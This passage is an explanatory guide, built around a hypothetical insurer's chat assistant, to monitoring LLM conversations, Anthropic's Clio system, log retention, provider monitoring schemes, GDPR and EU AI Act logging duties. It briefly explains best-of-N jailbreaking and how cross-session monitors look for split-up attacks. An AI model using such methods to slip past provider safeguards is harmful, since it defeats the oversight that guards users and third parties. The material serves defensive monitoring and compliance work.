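Giving a detector more text to read doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared detectors that use the context of a conversation. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful conversation as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored almost 1 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on a set written by people, on which Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. An insurer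 that tested only on synthetic conversations could have chosen either detector.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with monitors designed to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. The monitors stayed below that rate on both collections of harmful exchanges, one of which contained conversations with several turns. But the share of harmful exchanges they caught varied greatly, depending on whether the underlying detector had been trained to judge unfinished text. A limit on false alarms is therefore of little use in predicting how many violations a monitor will miss.

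A reasonable argument for judging each turn separately is that a model's bad behaviour in the first few turns could influence the verdict on a later, good reply. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) therefore withheld the earlier conversation from its judge and provided a description of the user's situation instead. This works in a simulation, where the researchers know the situation, but the insurer usually has only the conversation.

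Length is a practical problem too. Rechecking the whole conversation after each new message means processing 55 messages for a ten-message conversation. Models can also overlook details in the middle of long texts. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat between people on a gaming platform, used groups of 50 lines as a compromise between context and length.

The insurer can choose how much text to check at a time based on the violation, since a false promise can show in a single exchange but growing distress may not. Flags on neighbouring replies, like repeated flags on one account, are not independent evidence. Akpinar and colleagues found that, in a set of conversations about delusions, flagged behaviours persisted from one reply to the next far more often than they would if the flags were independent.

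### Clio and the search for unexpected patterns

All these checks need somebody to describe the violation first. In 2024 Anthropic published a system called Clio that groups similar conversations, so that analysts can notice patterns they weren't looking for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Ordinary software records simple facts such as the number of turns.
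2. Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups of near neighbours, called clusters.
4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
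6. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
7. Clio arranges the clusters into broader and narrower topics, and analysts explore them on a map.

To validate Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 synthetic conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the insurer could have processed a day's conversations for about $25 at 2024 prices.

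When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it leaves out the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts. In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. They were part of a coordinated spam operation, although no single conversation broke the rules, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections.

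Clio can also help improve other checks. Anthropic had a model rate conversations for concerning content and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that safety classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements helped reveal classifier errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. The model's ratings could also be wrong, so people need to review the disagreements to find out which system made the mistake.

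Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. The insurer's five false promises a day would add up to about 150 in a month. Those might form a visible cluster, but only if they resembled one another more than they resembled ordinary refund questions. Clio also can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic doesn't punish users based on a cluster alone.

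Anthropic renamed its Clio system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, *Clio* (2024). That month, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described a trial in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

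The trial also showed that such a system can easily produce misleading results, because a badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong categories, and the mistake is hard to notice when researchers can't read the conversations. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

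Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. If the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them, so the question needs to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". The summaries also tend to exaggerate, and may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". About 3% of conversations in the original validation didn't clearly fit their cluster's description. The published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgments about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings.

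Outside experts disagree about how well Clio protects privacy. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London examined the clusters from the trial and could not identify any users. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats and found that its layered protections can fail. The paper disputes that the audit rules this out.

An insurer could use a similar system to decide which checks to build. If a cluster called "customers asking why their refund has not arrived" doubled in a week, somebody should investigate even if no check had flagged a violation. The insurer would still need a check with known error rates to measure how often the assistant had wrongly promised those refunds.

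### Signs that monitoring is failing

One warning sign is that the number of flags rises and falls with traffic. At a precision of 1.8%, nearly all the flags are false, so 20% more conversations would produce about 50 more flags a day. Doubling the number of real violations would add only four or five. Chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 16, so nobody would notice that increase.

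Dividing the number of flags by the number of conversations removes the effect of changes in traffic, but it doesn't show whether the check still works. To test that, the insurer could add 20 invented conversations with known violations to the check's input each week, marked so that they don't enter the real statistics. If the check normally catches 18 of them but catches only nine one week, something has broken, even if the total number of flags looks normal.

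A growing queue is another sign. If two reviewers can each read 80 flagged conversations a day and 255 arrive, 2,850 would be waiting after 30 days. About 50 of those would contain real violations, and a new flag would wait nearly 18 days. The insurer should track the age of the oldest unread flag as well as the number of flags. A manager can clear the queue by raising the threshold for a flag, but the check will then miss more violations. Reviewers can also clear it by closing flags without reading them, which is tempting when 56 out of 57 are false. Some of the invented violations should reach the reviewers too, to test whether this is happening.

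Disagreement between reviewers can be hard to see because they agree about nearly all the conversations that contain no violation. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags ten as violations, but only two of those are the same. They agree on 98.4% of all the conversations, but on only two of the 18 that either flagged. *Cohen's kappa*, which adjusts agreement for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, would be about 0.19.

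The reviewers in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* did much better, agreeing on 111 of 115 decisions about whether a rule had a matching control (kappa 0.89) before they discussed their answers. To confirm that the many easy negatives weren't responsible for the high agreement, the study also calculated agreement on positive cases alone, which was 0.91. In the Ash study, reviewers agreed on 97% of 343 conversations. This figure is more meaningful than the 98.4% in the invented example because almost a quarter of the conversations were positive.

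If its reviewers disagree often, the insurer can't calculate precision or sensitivity reliably, because it doesn't know which verdicts are correct. It should check for a gap in the rule before changing the detector. For example, one reviewer may be counting "you should get your money back" as a promise while the other isn't.

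## How long to keep records and who may read them

The insurer needs stored conversations, and people allowed to read them, to measure how often its checks are wrong. Investigators also need old conversations, because a customer may complain about a false promise five weeks after the assistant made it, and the questions about receipts and foreign hospitals looked suspicious only after they had continued for nineteen days. But a thief can copy stored conversations, the other side in a lawsuit can demand them, and an employee can look up her neighbour's.

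### What six months of conversations amounts to

Suppose an average model call contains 4,000 tokens of input and output. English text has roughly four characters per token, and a character usually takes up one byte, so the call takes up 16 kilobytes, a little less than the 20 assumed earlier. The insurer would store

300,000 calls × 16 kilobytes = 4.8 gigabytes a day,

or about 880 gigabytes over 183 days. (Six months is also the minimum that the EU AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems.) At an illustrative price of 2p per gigabyte a month, this would cost about £18 a month. Backups and search indexes could multiply the bill by five and it would still be trivial for an insurer.

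The same 880 gigabytes would contain 9.15 million conversations, many of them about illnesses, deaths and money. If the insurer deleted the text after 30 days, a thief who copied everything would get 1.5 million conversations, 84% fewer, but the insurer would no longer have the relevant text when the complaint arrived in week five. The usual reason to delete records is therefore their sensitivity rather than their volume.

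### Different periods for different records

The insurer doesn't have to choose one period for everything. The periods below are illustrative.

| Record | Period | Main use | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 183 days | Disputes about wording; replays | Exposure of whatever customers typed |
| Metadata, such as times, versions and document identifiers | 2 years | Tracing faults; comparing one year with the next | Shows who asked for help, and when |
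| Flags and reviewers' decisions | 13 months | Recognising repeated misuse, or a repeated false alarm | An old suspicion can count against an innocent customer |
| Summaries and topic labels | 13 months | Finding slow patterns | Mistakes that nobody can check after the text is gone |

Topic labels should outlast the text because a misuser can spread his questions over months. If he asks the fourteen questions about receipts and hospitals once a week, the series takes 91 days, and a 30-day window never contains more than five of them. With 13 months of labels, the insurer could see the topics of all fourteen.

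But labels and summaries can be wrong. If a model summarises a conversation as "customer threatened staff" when the customer was quoting a film, a reviewer can correct the mistake only while the text exists. Once the text is gone, the insurer should treat the summary as a reason to look at newer evidence, never as proof of what the customer said.

Flagged text needs its own retention rule. When a reviewer clears a flag, the text should go back to its normal deletion date, though the record of the decision can be kept. The insurer's check for false promises flags about 255 conversations a day, of which about 250 contain no violation. Keeping every flagged conversation for two years would mean storing about 186,000 customer conversations, about 183,000 of them innocent.

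Deletion also has to cover copies of conversations, which end up in backups, analysts' spreadsheets, saved inputs for replays and the labelled examples used to train a classifier. To test deletion, the insurer could plant an invented conversation containing a unique phrase and search every store for that phrase on day 184.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

These periods apply only to the insurer's own copies. How long the provider keeps its copies depends on the contract, and even zero data retention has limits. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic sets up zero data retention separately for each organisation, so a new subsidiary wouldn't automatically have it.

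The exceptions are fairly broad. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years. It may also keep any data the law requires it to. Some features need storage to work, so Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests at once, for 29 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. The arrangement also doesn't cover the user profiles that help Anthropic tell an insurer's customers apart, although these contain no conversation text.

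An engineer could use these features by mistake, because the API accepts the request even though the data isn't covered. Anthropic's separate arrangement for US health data is stricter and rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature. If someone at the insurer moved its nightly summaries to batch processing, a day's conversations could stay on Anthropic's servers for a month. The insurer should block ineligible features in its own software.

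Anthropic's pages are less clear about customers without a special arrangement. According to the same page, the API does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain advanced models. But the company's page on commercial retention gives a standard period of 30 days, and its console labels the 30-day setting "Standard". An insurer should rely on its contract and check the setting in the console.

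OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic introduced a stricter retention rule for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. They include the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use, and the generally available Fable models. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already retained conversations on those plans.

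The company's main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud keep the data in their own environments when customers reach the model through them, while Anthropic handles it for customers of its own API.

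In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find the same kinds of pattern while customers keep zero data retention. Its existing checks for those customers examined each interaction separately. Axios reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Together the questions suggest an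 attack, though a defender could ask any one of them.

The text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert. The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation even after an alert, but the company can use the alert to decide whether to restrict the customer.

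This leaves a wrongly flagged customer with an awkward choice. Suppose the system mistakes an insurer's training material about fraud for actual fraud. The insurer could prove the mistake by sending OpenAI the conversations, giving up the privacy it had negotiated, or it could argue without them and hope that OpenAI believes it.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that the company was building a system in which customers would keep the data on their own infrastructure. The Stack quotes him as saying that the two companies had reached the same solution. Anthropic announced the system on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its launch as a public beta in November.

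According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. No Anthropic employee has to review what these systems flag. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so choosing the first does not include the other two. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company charges for storage and data transfers.

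According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. If the software finds a possible problem, both companies receive an alert, but Anthropic cannot open the related conversations.

The customer's alert, called a Safety Case, includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). It contains no conversation text. The customer's security team is supposed to review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic.

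Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored safety records can contain prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, but in a protected format that staff at the company using Claude cannot read directly. An insurer would therefore benefit from keeping its own readable log with the same identifiers as Anthropic's alerts. Otherwise it could receive an alert about transcript 48213 and have no practical way to find out what its customer wrote.

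Exame also reports that the system covers requests through Anthropic's main Messages API, but not uploaded files, batch results or sessions of its hosted agents.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | With the customer; OpenAI was developing an encrypted option on its own machines | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
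| Who holds the keys | Normally Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What the provider gets from a flag | Access for approved reviewers | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Exceptions | Longer retention after a flag or for legal reasons | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Files, batches and hosted agents |

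### Did Anthropic drop its rule?

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the September announcement as a reversal. Anthropic had indeed promised that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready.

Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as it stood in late November 2026, still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days, including for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. Zero data retention is available only to eligible customers, for a limited time, as a step towards Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Anthropic's API returns an error if an organisation calls Fable 5 with neither the required retention setting nor an exception.

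Metz reports that customers who move to the new system must still retain prompts and responses for 30 days on their own cloud services. "Zero data retention" then means only that Anthropic itself retains nothing.

The exception might not help the insurer. Anthropic offers it for customers' "own internal business applications", and a chat assistant for policyholders may not count as one, so the insurer would have to ask. The insurer could also keep the assistant on an older Claude model with ordinary zero data retention and turn on 30-day retention in a separate workspace where its programmers use Fable.

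### What outsiders can check

Both systems now exist outside the companies' announcements, but there is very little independent evidence of how well they work. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, but the article does not mention one, so its publication remains unconfirmed. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that without the paper nobody outside OpenAI could check the central claim, that the system finds patterns across interactions without OpenAI's staff reading any of them.

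The evidence for Anthropic's system comes mainly from Anthropic and its customers. More than 100 customers helped design it, and Abdullahi names Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe as private testers. Their involvement is good evidence that large companies find the storage arrangement acceptable, but it doesn't show how many attacks the monitoring catches or how many alerts are false. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated company now has to staff the alert queue itself. Without a false-alert rate, the insurer can't estimate how many people that will take.

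Even if the customer holds the encryption keys, a program has to decrypt the text to examine it, so the customer also needs to know what that program sends out. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design of OpenAI's system entirely feasible and expects verification to be the hard part. He also says that zero data retention shifts forensic investigation to the customer.

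One possible answer is *remote attestation*, in which hardware gives a distant party cryptographic evidence of which software it is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such techniques can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are a problem because a customer who has checked one version of the scanner cannot be certain about the next.

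OpenAI is also testing a service called Private Inference, which would keep the text hidden from OpenAI while the model processes it. The Russian article reports that the test began in November with a small group of companies. The service would prevent a curious employee at the provider from reading the text, but it wouldn't change how long the insurer keeps its own log.

A useful independent test would mix simulated attacks, split across several sessions and accounts, into ordinary traffic. The tester would count the attacks the system caught and the innocent customers it flagged, and would record everything that left the customer's infrastructure. Some attacks should be spread across several customers' separate stores. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to detect coordination between accounts, but neither company has explained in its announcement how its system would connect evidence held under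 different customers' keys.

Customer-held records also work badly when the customer is involved in the misuse. The insurer has good reason to investigate if its key is stolen, but a reseller that profits from fraudulent accounts does not, and the provider would have only an alert as evidence. Limiting these systems to approved organisations reduces this risk, though an approved company can still have a dishonest employee in charge of the alerts.

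### When a court overrides deletion

A court order can also override a company's promise to delete records. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had deleted. The news organisations suing OpenAI wanted to look for outputs that reproduced their articles and worried that deletion would destroy the evidence.

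OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. All other users lost the promise of deletion within 30 days, through no action of their own. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved.

A separate dispute concerned a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Given those dates, the sample came from OpenAI's existing records, not from the chats that the preservation order had saved. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of it was irrelevant to the case, and wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang considered the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality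 order sufficient protection, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

Both sides had a reasonable case. A search for copied articles would miss conversations that help show how rarely ChatGPT copies, which may matter to OpenAI's defence. But even with names removed, some conversations would identify the users who wrote them.

The sample is as large as 400 days of the insurer's conversations, so a demand for that many could cover every conversation the insurer holds. An insurer's deletion software should therefore be able to suspend deletion for one customer, one date range or one kind of dispute. Otherwise, the legal department's only safe response to a lawsuit about a single £180 refund might be to stop all deletion. Using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards wouldn't prevent such demands, because the insurer would hold the records.

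### Who reads consumer chats

People who use consumer chat products have less control over their records than business customers do. Axios notes that zero data retention doesn't cover OpenAI's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic excludes its consumer plans too.

People may read users' chats to investigate abuse, answer a support request or improve the models. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, refer the case to the police. A company may still read a user's chats for safety reasons if she has refused to let it train on them, because the two permissions are separate.

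The readers may also work for another company. Press reports in September 2026 covered OpenAI's use of contractors. Contractors can follow the same rules as employees, but each additional company with access is another place where someone can copy a conversation, and users may not expect outsiders to read their messages. If the insurer hires an outside firm to review its flags, it should show reviewers one conversation at a time on a system that prevents bulk export, and disclose the outside access in its privacy notice to customers.

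The insurer could borrow the access rules Anthropic describes for covered models. Nobody would have standing access to the text. A reviewer would open a conversation from a case, give a reason, and see only what that case required. The system would record the reviewer's name, the time and the case number in a log the reviewer couldn't edit. Each week, someone from another department would look for conversations opened without a matching case, such as a motor claims employee reading her neighbours' travel conversations, and ask for an explanation.

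The log of who has read users' conversations should be kept longer than the conversations themselves. Otherwise, a customer who learns eight months later that an employee has been repeating her medical history could not find out who had read it.

### A log left open to the internet

Access rules protect a log store only if someone applies them to it. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and chat messages in plain text. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database. The discovery doesn't show whether anyone else had already copied the data.

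The entries dated from 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings. Short retention would therefore not have prevented this leak, although a year of entries would have made it much worse. The database seems to have been an operational log, which engineers use to find faults, and people may forget that such logs contain conversations. The insurer should search its error logs and test systems for customers' text before it spends money protecting the official conversation store.

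### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns much of this into law through two principles, which the UK's version also contains. *Data minimisation* means a company may process only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. *Storage limitation* means it may keep the data in a form that identifies people for no longer than that purpose requires.

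The regulation doesn't say how many days to keep chat logs. The insurer has to choose a period and be able to justify it, so every row of its retention schedule needs a stated purpose. "Resolving disputes about what the assistant promised" is specific enough, unlike "it might be useful one day", and the insurer can use its own complaints to check how long that purpose requires the text. Suppose 95% of such complaints arrive within 120 days and 99% within 170. Keeping the text for 183 days would be easy to defend, but keeping it for five years to cover the last 1% would be much harder.

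Data minimisation applies from the day a record is created. If a customer explains that she cancelled her trip because of chemotherapy, the insurer may need the reason to decide her refund, but an employee counting refusals doesn't need to see it. The GDPR also gives health data extra protection, so the insurer needs a specific legal ground for processing it as well as an ordinary one.

The law still applies to a record after a code replaces a person's name if someone can still connect the code with that person. A count of 412 cancelled trips in March normally identifies nobody, so an insurer could keep it indefinitely.

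Customers can also ask for a copy of their data or, in some circumstances, for its deletion. The insurer may refuse to delete what it needs for a legal claim, such as the conversation behind a disputed refund, but the claim wouldn't normally justify keeping the same customer's unrelated questions about pet insurance. To separate the two, the insurer has to be able to find all the conversations linked to an account, including any that staff copied into training examples.

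GDPR doesn't prohibit a provider from keeping conversations for 30 days, but the insurer would need to show that the retention was necessary for a legitimate purpose, put the right contract in place and tell its customers. Willing therefore goes too far in writing that storing data for Anthropic's 30-day rule violates GDPR. The Next Web more cautiously calls retention by a provider "awkward to sign off".

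Moving the records to the insurer's own cloud account removes some of that awkwardness, but the insurer is still responsible for them. It also needs to know which company processes them on its behalf, because a customer who wants her conversation deleted shouldn't have to work out who has it. That company is Anthropic for Anthropic's own API and, according to Anthropic, the cloud provider for Amazon Bedrock.

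## Auditing the records and meeting legal duties

The GDPR limits how long the insurer may keep records about people. The EU AI Act can require the insurer to create records and keep them for a minimum period, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The logs must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by the companies that build and use it. For remote biometric identification, the article prescribes exact fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify which data to record (appliedAI Institute, *Record-keeping*).

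Articles 19 and 26 require both the Act's "provider" and "deployer" to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system in use and warn the provider about risks and serious incidents.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data about the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and within 10 if someone may have died as a result. Serious incidents include serious harm to someone's health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it wouldn't shorten the time before discovery, which made up most of the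 delay in the Medicare case.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it allows the European Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for certain products whose own rules protect people equally well.

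### Who counts as the provider

Under the Act, a provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This isn't the same as a model provider. The insurer's assistant carries the insurer's name, so the insurer would be its provider. The insurer would also be the deployer, because it uses the assistant under its own authority. The company that rents out the model would be the provider of a general-purpose model and would have separate duties.

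*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for the finished system's compliance. But the model's provider has to give that company only fairly general information about the model, while more detailed technical documentation goes to the authorities. The company could therefore be legally responsible for a system it can't fully inspect.

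The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. The insurer could use this agreement to ask for advance notice of model changes and for hourly counts of its calls, which an auditor would find useful.

If the insurer instead bought a finished chatbot for general questions and then used it to price life insurance, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The seller would normally have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give the insurer targeted access for testing. The seller would have none of these duties if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, so the insurer should check for that restriction before buying.

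### Why the insurer's chatbot may fall outside

The assistant as described is probably not high-risk. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. The annex also covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not answering questions about travel cover or paying a £180 refund. A chatbot outside the high-risk category still has to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. (The Act would apply to a British insurer only if it offered the assistant in the EU or people used its output there.)

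The classification depends on the system's purpose, which can change quickly. If a product manager lets the assistant quote health-insurance premiums based on customers' descriptions of their illnesses, the system becomes high-risk even though the model and most of the code stay the same. The Act doesn't divide systems into model, application and user layers, but its duties would then apply to those layers roughly as follows.

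| Duty | Who has it | Layers it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recording (Article 12) | The Act's provider | Mainly the application, including the calls it makes to the model |
| Keeping logs for six months (Articles 19 and 26) | The Act's provider and deployer | Any layer whose logs they control, which usually excludes the model provider's internal logs |
| Monitoring the system in use (Article 26) | The deployer | Application and user |
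| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | The Act's provider | All three, depending on the risk |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | The Act's provider | Often the user layer, or harm that no log contains |

An investigation into unfair premiums would also need records designed for that purpose. In the 85 machine-learning projects that Foalem and colleagues examined, 89% of the calls to responsible-AI software concerned privacy and only 2% concerned fairness. The insurer shouldn't assume that its engineers have recorded what a discrimination audit needs.

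### The unfinished logging standards

Companies hope that technical standards will supply the detail missing from Article 12. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, and companies are meant to use it with a risk management system.

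The standard's latest reported status is final draft, the stage that normally comes immediately before publication. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had just reached this stage. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a final draft of the European version on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

Europe is writing a companion standard, prEN 18229-1. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, in a version from January 2026, gives 14 June 2027 as the date for European adoption of the international standard. If both dates are met, companies will have roughly six months to apply the published standards before the first high-risk duties begin. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late standards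 as one reason compliance has been a heavier burden than expected.

Until then, companies can work from the 488 questions that Punzi and colleagues developed with staff from a bank, which cover Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation requirements. One question on Article 12 is which outputs or patterns the company treats as signs that the system might present a risk. For health-insurance quotes, the insurer might answer that it watches for a sudden rise in premiums for one age group, and would then need to log each quote with the customer's age. Punzi and colleagues leave it to future work to evaluate the questions empirically.

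*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), by Driouich, Cao and colleagues, describes software that looks for gaps in companies' questionnaire answers. It covers five kinds of logging gap:

- missing types of event
- missing fields, or outputs that nobody can connect to their inputs
- retention of less than six months
- manual or partial recording
- no link to the version of the system

In a test on 41 questionnaire items from nine systems, the software correctly identified every retention gap, a task that only required comparing the stated period with six months. Some of its other criteria seem stricter than the law. For example, it treats an operator's identity as a mandatory field, although Article 12 prescribes fields only for biometric identification.

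The larger problem is that a questionnaire reports only what a company believes or claims about its logs. If the insurer writes that it keeps logs for six months, but an old script deletes everything after 30 days, the answer will look fine even though it is wrong. An auditor therefore has to test the records themselves.

### Comparing the log with the bill

She should begin by checking whether the log is complete, because the other tests depend on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the model provider bills the insurer for 300,000 calls on one day and the insurer's log contains 298,500. The log is missing 1,500 calls, or 0.5%. (Providers often charge by the token, so the number of calls may come from a usage report.)

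How much this matters depends on which calls are missing. Suppose the assistant pays 3,000 refunds that day, each requested by one model call. If the log lost calls at random, it would be missing about 15 of those requests, typically give or take 4. If all 1,500 missing calls were refund requests, it would be missing half of the refund requests, although it would still be 99.5% complete overall.

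The auditor can't read the missing calls, but she can look for their effects in other systems. She searches the log for the call that requested each of the 3,000 payments in the payment system. If 15 payments have no matching call, random loss is a reasonable explanation. If 1,500 have none, the fault is in how the insurer logs refunds, perhaps because some requests still pass through old software that never writes to the log. She can repeat this test for document searches and transfers to human staff.

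She should also check when the calls went missing. At an average of 208 calls a minute, a logging service that stopped for about seven minutes would lose 1,500 calls. That gap would be fairly harmless if nothing unusual happened in those minutes, but one that appeared every night while an agent was processing claims would be much more worrying.

The auditor can also compare token counts. If the missing calls account for 4% of the day's tokens but only 0.5% of its calls, they were about eight times as long as average. The auditor might then look at conversations in which customers uploaded long documents.

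Equal totals don't prove that the log is complete, because errors can cancel out. If the log has 1,500 fewer entries than the record it is checked against, but 1,000 of its entries are duplicates, it is missing 2,500 calls. If both records have an identifier for each call, the auditor should match the identifiers instead of comparing totals.

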